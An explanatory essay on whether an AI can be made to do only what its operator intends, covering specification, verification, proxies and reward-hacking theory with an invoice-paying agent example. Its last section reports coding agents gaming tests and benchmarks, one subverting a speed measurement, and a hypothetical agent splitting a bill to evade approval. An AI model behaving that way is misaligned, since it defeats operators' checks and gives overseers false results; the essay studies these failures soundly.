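# Can a machine be made to do only what its operator intends? The limits of specification and verification

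## What would it mean for a machine to do only what its operator intends?

A simple proposal for making artificial intelligence safe is to build systems that do what their operators intend and nothing else. The operator is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts and whose instructions it should follow. Such a system could still serve a bad operator, but it would not surprise a good one, and much of the worry about AI is about surprises. Both the proposal and the debate over whether it makes sense are older than today's AI systems. An early exchange appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960.

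Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it, and that it therefore always stays under their control. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the rules for winning do not match what the country wants. Speed makes these problems worse because a fast machine may finish before anyone has the information to know that it needs stopping. Wiener concluded that people had better be certain that the purpose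 they give a machine is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program at IBM had learned to beat him, replied that September. Wiener had cited such programs as machines that escape their makers' full control. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel answered, and malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Two decades later, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and recalled that in 1952 Wiener himself had seen the dangers of machines as only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

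Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they seemed to. Samuel was talking about where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener about whether those goals match what anybody wanted. They can both be right about the bottle factory, which pursued only the goal its owner gave it and still bankrupted him. The problem lies in Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, which follow from what the programmer wrote but may not follow from what the programmer had in mind. Samuel's premise also fits modern neural networks less well, because their developers choose the data and write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows.

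### From intent to behaviour

A machine does what its operator intends only if four things agree: the intent, the specification, the implementation and the behaviour. The intent is what the operator wants from the system, and operators usually put only part of it into words. A specification is any explicit statement of what the system should do, such as an instruction in English, a numerical reward or a formula. The implementation is the program or trained network that should meet the specification. The behaviour is what the implementation does in the world, which includes other people, institutions such as banks, and events such as power cuts.

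Engineers have long made similar distinctions. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish a system's function (what people intend it to do), the specification that describes the function, and the behaviour that carries it out. On their account, a service can fail because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe the function.

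A company might use an agent to pay its bills. An agent here is an AI model (a trained neural network such as a large language model) that acts through tools. This one reads the invoice database and sends payments. The company instructs it to pay every approved invoice once, on time. Something can go wrong at any step from the instruction to the payments.

The company has no single intent for an agent to satisfy. The finance director is short of cash and takes "on time" to mean the due date, while the chief accountant wants every bill settled within ten days to earn the early-payment discount.

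Now suppose they agree, and someone writes the "once" part as the rule "never pay the same invoice number twice." A supplier resends an old bill under a new number, a clerk approves it, and the agent pays for the same goods again. The agent has followed the rule, so the fault lies in the specification.

An implementation can be faulty even when the specification is sound. For example, the agent sends a payment, but the bank's confirmation goes missing. The agent then finds no record of the payment and sends it again, even though the rule forbids the second payment.

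A machine can also work as designed and still fail because its designers made a false assumption about the world. The agent sends its payment order on the morning of the due date, as planned. Its designers assumed that the bank settles payments the same day, but today is a public holiday, so the money arrives late.

The two duplicate payments look identical on the company's bank statement, but one calls for a better rule and the other for a better program. Real failures can be even harder to classify. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a ground software file supplied data for the trajectory models in English units instead of metric. NASA's *SWE-055*, a handbook entry on checking requirements, describes a mismatch between two documents. The interface documentation called for metric units, while the data came in English units "per the requirements". Whether the programmers violated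 the specification depends on which document counts as the specification.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that an implementation meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification says what the operator intends. NASA's *IV&V Overview* phrases the pair as questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" (Usage varies a little. NASA also counts trials of finished software in its intended surroundings as validation.)

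Good verification ought to catch the invoice agent making a payment twice after a lost confirmation. It would miss a second payment for a bill that was sent again under a new invoice number, since paying a new number breaks no rule. Only validation could catch that error, because it requires someone to ask whether the invoice number is really what the company cares about.

Verification, unlike validation, can sometimes be done by mathematical proof, because a program and a formula are both texts, though the proof is limited by what it assumes. Validation compares a specification with what a person intends. Nobody can prove a theorem about what the finance director has in mind without first writing it down, and what they write is another specification that somebody has to validate.

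Neither check can show whether the world will match the designers' assumptions. Avižienis and colleagues treat this as a question of coverage, meaning how well the situations engineers analyze represent those that will arise in use. They think checking this precisely takes a mastery of the technology and its use that "exceeds by far what is generally achievable". They add that specifications are likely to contain faults, as any system does.

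### Why "only" is the hard word

An operator can easily show that the agent can pay approved invoices by giving it some and then checking the bank statement. Showing that it does nothing else takes far more work.

For any situation *s*, let *R(s)* be the actions the operator requires, *P(s)* the actions the operator permits, and *B(s)* the actions the agent takes. The agent does what its operator intends if *B(s)* includes everything in *R(s)*, and it does *only* what its operator intends if *B(s)* includes nothing outside *P(s)*. Both conditions must hold for every *s* that could arise. In practice, people can list the situations in which they need the agent to act and check those, but they have no such list of the situations in which it might do something else.

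The number of situations grows quickly. If twenty yes-or-no facts about an invoice matter (such as whether it is in a foreign currency, whether the supplier has changed banks, and whether anyone disputes part of it), there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, for a single invoice. Whether a payment satisfies "once" depends on the whole history of earlier payments, so the order in which invoices arrive matters too.

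Computer security researchers met this problem early. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use of information "a negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use does little to reveal flaws, since nobody notices an improper path to a file while everybody takes the proper one.

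They also show how a seemingly simple question about access leads to others. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, if the invoice agent can edit the database that records approvals, "it pays only approved invoices" is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

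Engineers of critical software check separately that it does nothing unintended. NASA has described its independent checkers as asking whether software behaves "exactly as intended", whether it avoids behaviour that nobody intended, and how it behaves under adverse conditions.

A machine could avoid all unintended effects only by doing nothing. Every payment, for example, has effects that nobody had in mind, such as slightly changing the bank's reserves and giving a clerk at the supplier something to file. The workable reading of "only what its operator intends" is that the machine takes no action the operator has not permitted, which requires the operator to have some idea in advance of what is permitted.

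### What counts as intent

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets that a designer might align an AI system with. These targets can require different actions when something looks odd, such as when a supplier bills £50,000 for a job it had quoted at £5,000 and a tired manager approves the invoice.

| Target | The agent does what… | With the £50,000 invoice, it might… |
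|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I instruct it to do | pay £50,000 |
| Expressed intentions | I intend it to do | hold the payment and ask about the extra zero |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour shows I prefer | pay, because managers have always waved this supplier's bills through |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | pay the £5,000 in the quote |
| Interests | is objectively best for me | delay even the £5,000, if the company needs the cash for wages |
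| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | pay the £5,000 early, if the supplier is a small firm in trouble |

Gabriel finds fault with all of them. A machine that follows instructions may take them too literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Revealed preferences are hard to infer, because many different goals would explain the same behaviour, and past behaviour shows little about what people want in rare events such as emergencies. People also act out of ignorance or addiction, and those who have had little may have learned to want little. Four years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Informed preferences can still be harmful, since a fully informed person may want to hurt someone. A machine that serves a person's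 interests could do wrong too, since theft may be in their interest. Aligning a machine with values requires deciding whose values to use.

The idea of a machine that does only what its operator intends belongs in the second row. Gabriel raises two objections to it. First, a system may need a broad understanding of language, culture and institutions to grasp the intention behind an instruction, which undermines the simplicity that made the idea appealing. Second, an intention may be irrational, misinformed or wicked, however clearly the operator expresses it. The second objection seems to me decisive against treating obedience to intent as the whole of AI safety, since an agent that perfectly obeyed a thief would help the thief steal. Whether anyone can build a perfectly obedient agent is a separate and difficult question.

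The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a narrower notion, now called intent alignment: an AI is aligned with an operator when it is *trying* to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motive, so an assistant who buys apples, mistakenly believing that the boss likes them, is aligned, and so is an invoice agent that pays twice by mistake. Intent alignment therefore does not guarantee that a machine does only what its operator intends. It is not necessary for that guarantee either, since a simple payment program with no motives might never make an error. Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise and that it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system. The definition is useful for distinguishing a machine that makes mistakes from one that pursues something other than what its operator wants, which is more alarming.

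Whichever notion of intent one picks, someone has to settle the intent before the outcome is known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. People can therefore describe almost any bad result afterwards as "unintended", which makes it impossible to test the claim that a system failed to follow intent. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what a person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention might have been just what its operators wanted. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, the system would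 be retroactively at fault under a standard based on consequences.

Whether a machine does what its operator intends is separate from whether the result is good. The invoice agent may follow the company's intent exactly and still pay a supplier who goes bankrupt the next day without delivering. It may also send money to the wrong account and get it back by luck, in which case it failed even though nobody lost any money.

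The company cannot decide every case when it fixes its intent beforehand. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and which people fill in as they go. The company may have no intention about an invoice in a currency that ceased to exist last week. But it can decide in advance what the agent should do in such cases, for instance hold the payment and ask, so that there is at least a fact about whether the agent complied.

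### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether a machine can *reliably* do only what its operator intends may be asking for any of three guarantees.

The strongest form of verification is a mathematical proof that no input can make the program violate its specification. For an agent that pays invoices, a proof might show that no invoice number ever receives two payments. This guarantee holds only if the specification is right and the formal model, the mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, is accurate. If a supplier resends a bill under a new number, the agent can pay the same bill twice and still meet the specification.

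A more modest guarantee is that the agent will fail only at a known, low rate. It might mishandle one invoice in 100,000, for example. A small firm might not see an error in a decade, but a payment processor that handles two million invoices a year should expect about twenty errors in that time. Großmann argues that near-perfect is not good enough, because rare failures add up over millions of uses. The rate also depends on the conditions under which it was measured, and a fraudster will deliberately send the kind of invoice that the agent gets wrong.

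The remaining guarantee is a limit on the damage a failure can do. The company might keep the agent's account separate and have the bank refuse to pay out more than £20,000 a day from it. Then, however often the agent fails, and even if it fails in ways nobody foresaw, the direct loss on any one day is at most £20,000, so long as the bank enforces the limit and the agent cannot raise it.

None of these implies the others. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still empty the account when it does, and one under a tight daily limit can still make small mistakes often. Avižienis and colleagues use "reliability" more narrowly, for continuity of correct service, but their test for dependability likewise requires a system to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". The operator decides what is acceptable. A company that can recover a mistaken payment with a phone call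 may settle for the daily limit and a tolerable error rate, but it would want much stronger assurances before letting the same agent sign contracts.

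## Why can an operator not write down everything that is meant?

The invoice agent paid a bill twice because the person who wrote "never pay the same invoice number twice" had not imagined that a supplier might resend an old bill under a new number. More care might have prevented this mistake, but care alone has not been enough for the lawyers, economists and programmers who have long tried to write complete instructions. Often the writer knew what mattered but could not measure it, or had never decided what they wanted.

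### Cases nobody foresaw

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that general words need a "core of settled meaning" for anyone to communicate a rule, but that a "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds the core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states.

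Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had argued that all language has it, because however carefully people define a word, a case may arise that the definition does not settle. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture beyond that of the words in its rules. Hart's own explanation suggests that it does. He traced the problem to lawmakers' relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. A park council that has never heard of electric scooters has no opinion about them, so clearer definitions of the words in its rule would not reveal one.

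Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that even the core meaning of a word settles how a rule applies. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the passenger broke the law as worded, although it was meant to stop people like the man with the pillow. Fuller concluded that people find a rule easy to apply only when they can see roughly what it is for.

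If Hart is right, an operator can rely on words in ordinary cases and needs help only at the edges. The invoice agent example gives Fuller some support. Suppose the police told the company an hour ago that one of its suppliers is a front for fraud. The instruction "pay every approved invoice" still clearly covers that supplier's approved invoice, but the company no longer wants to pay it. Hart could answer that the rule still applies and that the company should change it. That is a respectable view of law, where people need to know in advance what a judge will do, but it is less useful to an operator whose agent sends the money before anyone has changed the rule.

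### What courts and custom supply

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and it usually works. To examine how, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, with a worker's contract. In theory, a complete contract could fix the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice, even a one-line agreement to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

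Economists give several reasons why contracts are incomplete. The people drafting a contract cannot think of everything, and working out a rare case may cost more than the case is worth. They leave out some matters because no court could verify them. They also leave gaps on purpose, when they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of rewards. For example, a goal that no known training method can teach is like a term that no court can enforce. They call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

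Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. She knows that a court or her community would read implied terms into the contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

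A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but custom also determines how much a broken vase matters in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The worker can judge what her community would condemn in each case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for machines will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

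A robot in 2018 had neither the worker's knowledge nor her stake in the outcome. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of writing about manners, property and contract law, which has narrowed the gap in knowledge, though whether a machine can reliably work out intent from such knowledge is a separate question. The machine still has no wages or reputation to lose. Courts also fill gaps in a contract after the event. That works for a dispute over peas, which money can settle, but a judgment two years later is little help to an operator who wants to know beforehand what an agent will do.

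### Omitted variables

Some goals are left out of a specification because the operator can't measure them, even though the operator knows they matter. A school wants its pupils to think creatively as well as pass tests, but it can only measure the test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that improving the incentive for the measurable part of a job can make overall performance worse. Paying teachers by test scores may draw effort away from everything the tests miss, so a fixed salary can work better.

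In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how much worse the outcome can be when a machine's objective omits some of what a person wants. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the machine a proxy, a measurable quantity to optimise in place of what the person wants, that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then improves the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

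Their first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the process could not have settled down.

For example, suppose the invoice agent has 100 units of effort to split between making payments (*x*) and checking for fraud (*y*), and the company rewards it only for payments. The table gives two versions of what the company actually values.

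| Payments *x* | Fraud checks *y* | Value if √*x* + √*y* | Value if ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | falls without limit as *y* nears 0 |

An agent that starts with 20 units on payments does some good at first, because the company was making too few payments. A manager watching the early results would see payments and profits rise together. Past the even split, each extra payment costs more in missed fraud than it earns. With square roots the damage stops at 10, but with logarithms it has no limit.

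The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value, the achievable states of the world that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. A machine that optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy will then eventually push value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition holds if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, which are common, tend to produce this.

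The proviso matters because few real quantities can fall forever. A company without fraud checks, for example, can lose only what a thief can reach. If a regulation forced the company to spend at least 10 units on checks, the agent would stop at 12.6 in the square-root case and 6.8 in the logarithmic one. In practice, then, the theorem's "arbitrarily low" means as low as the omitted quantity can go, which may be tolerable for a bank account with a daily limit.

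The model also assumes that the machine optimises without end and that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax both assumptions. If the machine must hold every omitted attribute constant, then with a suitable proxy any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the machine would then have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's revisions. The requirement that change be slow reflects Wiener's worry about machines too fast for anyone to stop.

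### Imperfect proxies

A proxy might include everything the operator cares about and still get the weights slightly wrong. People often invoke Goodhart's law here, the observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to lead to perverse results. The law takes its name from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. As usually stated, the law doesn't specify the conditions under which such results occur.

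Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply some conditions. They consider policies, meaning complete rules for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. Let *J*₁(π) be the average true reward from following policy π, and *J*₂(π) the average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

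*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

The proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. If it never did, raising the proxy score could never lower the true score.

Whether a simplified goal is safe can depend on details that the person who simplified it was trying to ignore. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot is given a proxy that scores each at 1. This proxy is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never has a lower true value than a set with a lower score. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy fails. It scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen alone at 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3.

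The cleaning robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or does not. The main theorem concerns much larger sets, such as all policies that may choose actions at random. If a set allows every probability to be adjusted slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, which simplifies nothing, or give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

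Suppose, for example, that handling a domestic invoice and handling a foreign one are each worth 1 to the company, but the proxy scores them at 1 and 0.9. A new policy handles, on average, 0.95 more domestic invoices and one fewer foreign invoice. The company loses 0.05, while the proxy score rises by 0.05. A smaller error in the weights would narrow the range of trades that raise the score but hurt the company, but it would not eliminate them. An agent that can freely vary the probabilities of its actions can always find such a trade, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action.

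The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many situations and actions and that the reward depends only on the current ones. It holds however the environment works. It also holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because they still leave room for small adjustments. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some useful, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding lists in which the policies differ along only a single dimension. It also proves a similar result for errors in a machine's model of its environment. On large sets of policies, a planner with an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if its reward is perfect.

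But the standard for an unhackable proxy is very strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the machine is to find it. Undervaluing a good policy also counts the same as overvaluing a bad one, so a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, even though the robot would never discover that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues partly agree, noting that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

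The theorem implies that an operator who optimises an imperfect proxy over a rich set of policies cannot prove that a higher proxy score never means a worse result by the operator's true goal. It does not establish how often or how badly things go wrong, which depends on the case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which even a small proxy reward for reaching a stepping stone towards the goal can make staying there forever the best policy by that proxy.

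### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. If so, an operator could not fully specify even an instruction to do no harm. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether a situation is harmful, and *I* the content of the specification. The entropy *H(O)* measures how uncertain someone is about *O* before consulting the specification, and the mutual information *I(O;I)* measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that *I(O;I)* < *H(O)* whenever harm is "external" to the specification, so some uncertainty remains.

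*I(O;I)* can never exceed *H(O)*, and the two are equal exactly when the specification determines the truth. Young's theorem adds to this standard result only the claim that the inequality is strict. The proof justifies this claim with the assertion that an external truth must contain information that the specification lacks, which is the conclusion it is supposed to prove.

The assertion is also not true in general. Suppose a payment harms the company exactly when the recipient is on a government sanctions list, and one payment in ten goes to someone on the list. *H(O)* is then about 0.47 bits. A specification that reads "refuse payments to anyone on the list" removes all 0.47 bits, even though the list is external to both the company and the specification.

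Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), restates the theorem for any external concept with *H(O)* > 0 and relies on the data processing inequality. That inequality implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, but not that processing must lose any. The sanctions list also satisfies the new premises.

The argument shows only that if harm depends on things no specification can capture, then every specification of harm is incomplete. The condition is plausible for harm in general, as Young's medical example shows. Doctors who must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five moderately injured ones may disagree about which choice does less harm, even if they agree on every medical fact. But this resembles Hart's indeterminacy of aim more than a loss of information. If the doctors have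 not settled what "less harm" means, there is no answer for the specification to leave out. Young acknowledges that the proof rests on assumptions others could challenge. The case against complete specification is better made separately for each concept, and it fails for some of them.

### What goes wrong in ordinary software

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft suggests that engineers find requirements hard to write, which makes theorems about idealised agents matter more. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software should interact with everything around it.

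Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies software safety, wrote in a 2020 column in *Communications of the ACM*, quoted by the computing blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Such accidents show that a program can meet all its requirements and still kill someone, but even a high share of them does not show that most requirements are faulty. Good teams catch most coding mistakes before release, so the remaining failures tend to be ones that checking the program against its requirements could not reveal. And after an accident, an investigator can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it.

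Leveson still sees value in writing requirements. In her 2024 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, she praises the Space Shuttle's on-board software, which was complex for its time but had extraordinarily few errors in flight, and criticises development methods that start design without first specifying requirements. She attributes much of today's unreliable software to how developers choose to work.

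### The parts that can be specified

Some kinds of software have excellent specifications. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor, should preserve the program's meaning, and mathematicians can state precisely what that involves. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from the formal verification company Galois, gives compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) as examples of "naturally formalizable" systems. Such systems have clean mathematical descriptions and clear boundaries, people agree on what they should do, and their descriptions change little as the systems evolve. These are also the systems that engineers have succeeded in verifying.

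Galois argues that such systems are "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche". It suggests that if aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified a widely used compiler within a year, enough money and mathematicians could do it, but if they demanded a verified web browser, nobody would know what to prove. The company's clients tend to give it either a two-slide presentation or a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois finds that a system departs from its document, the client often replies that the difference does not matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

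The PDF file format proved hard to specify, although it looks like a much easier case because it has a maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many independent implementations. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it in a project for the US defence research agency DARPA. Users blame the PDF reader when a file will not open, so each reader repairs malformed files in a slightly different way. Most of the files in a large collection turned out to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois's final specification did not match what real readers do, or settle what they should do.

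The author also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." That seems right about whole systems, but it understates the value of partial specifications, which the article itself recommends. The programming language Rust, for instance, has a checker that rules out memory errors in safe programs without anyone describing what those programs are for.

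An operator can do the same. The company cannot list every payment it would want, but it can define a set it is confident is acceptable, such as payments under £5,000 to suppliers it has dealt with for a year, and forbid the rest. The agent will then refuse some payments the company would have welcomed, which could be serious for a hospital waiting on an urgent order from a new supplier. But a specification that deliberately errs towards forbidding too much is much easier to write than one that is exactly right.

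## How do present AI systems follow the instruction and miss the intent?

A rule that forbids too much protects the company only if the agent follows it. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments above £5,000, asks its invoice agent to clear the backlog, and a month later finds payments that nobody wanted. At least four faults could have caused them, and the remedy for one may not fix another.

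| Cause | What the invoice agent might do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Take "by 3/4" to mean 4 March when the company meant 3 April | A clearer instruction, or a question before paying |
| Faulty measure | Mark disputed invoices as closed, because its score counts closed invoices | A better score |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pay a forged invoice, because every invoice with that layout was genuine in training | More varied training cases |
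| Knowing violation | Split a £9,000 bill in two to avoid the manager, while noting that the limit exists to prevent this | Different training, and tighter limits on what the agent can reach |

Explanation does little to prevent a knowing violation, because the agent already understands what the company would explain. One cause can also lead to another. If a faulty score rewards rule-breaking throughout training, the finished agent may keep breaking rules that it can state.

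### What training leaves undecided

The standard example of a faulty measure is an agent in a boat-racing video game that OpenAI described in 2016. Its designers wanted it to race well but rewarded it for points, so it learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race (Rudner and Toner, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, 2021).

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward correctly specifies what its designers want. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but in training the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Großmann describes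 this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, as a model behaving competently in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but that fix requires designers to anticipate that the coin's position matters.

Ordinary programs fail in unforeseen cases too, but their text settles what they will do. A line that reads "if the amount exceeds £5,000, hold the payment" gives an answer for every amount, including amounts nobody tested, and a programmer can read it. A trained network also gives an answer for every input, but nobody wrote that answer down. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise its average reward over a list of training cases *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ:

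(1/*n*) × [*r*(*x*₁, π(*x*₁)) + … + *r*(*x*ₙ, π(*x*ₙ))],

where π(*x*) is what the network does in case *x* and *r* is the reward for doing it. Cases outside the list do not appear in the sum. Two networks that act alike on all *n* cases therefore earn the same reward, however much they differ everywhere else.

Many different rules can fit the same training data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an invoice can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If an agent learns in training to pay or hold correctly for 10,000 of those combinations, 1,038,576 remain, and 2¹⁰³⁸⁵⁷⁶ different rules for paying and holding fit the training perfectly. Training tends to favour simple patterns, which is why networks handle new cases as well as they do, but the simpler pattern may not be the intended one. For example, "run to the right" is a simpler pattern than "find the coin".

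### Near misses and faulty measures

A capable agent may solve a problem close to the one the user reported, but not the same. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent in 75.3% of the failed runs either skipped the check that mattered to the user or tested a stand-in for it. For example, an agent might repair an internal routine and confirm that it works while the live service still uses the old behaviour. Whether this is misreading or carelessness, it would help to state which behaviour the agent has to check.

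Tests are a measure too, and an agent can pass them without building what they are supposed to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden tests that combine the same features. One agent's system passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Agents sometimes produced such gaps by memorising the visible tests. More often, they built the features separately, so that each passed its own test but could not work with the others, which can happen without any intention to cheat. One agent wrote a database that handled individual kinds of query but broke when a query combined them.

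*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports a more blatant case from a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple kind of database, about six times faster. The new version passed the tests, but it no longer stored data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected value instead of retrieving it.

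In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Stoica and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps. The written requirements omitted something any engineer would take for granted, that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The test data was also predictable, whereas in real use nobody can calculate a customer's address from its position in a list. Adding the missing requirement would not have exposed the program as long as the test data stayed predictable. Stoica and colleagues point out that this kind of failure requires no deception by the agent, and that agents search for shortcuts far faster than human engineers do.

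Other groups ran into the same problem within weeks. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) describes giving an agent $50 to build a fast key-value store and getting "a more convincing violation of our intent". Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a blog post by database specialists, examines an AI-written engine reported to run 22 to 61 times as fast as two established systems. The post calculates that one of those systems already ran a standard set of queries in about 540 milliseconds, and that moving the data through memory takes about 280, so a general-purpose engine could not be 22 times faster. The agents had prepared special data structures for individual queries. In a supposedly fairer version, they had hard-coded the pattern the benchmark uses to number its customers and orders.

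Sometimes an implausible result reveals that an AI agent has cheated. *InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to speed up the software that runs a language model. One agent subverted the measurement, and its entry reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) a second. The entry still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6. If the agent had claimed a 30% improvement by the same means, it would have been much harder to catch.

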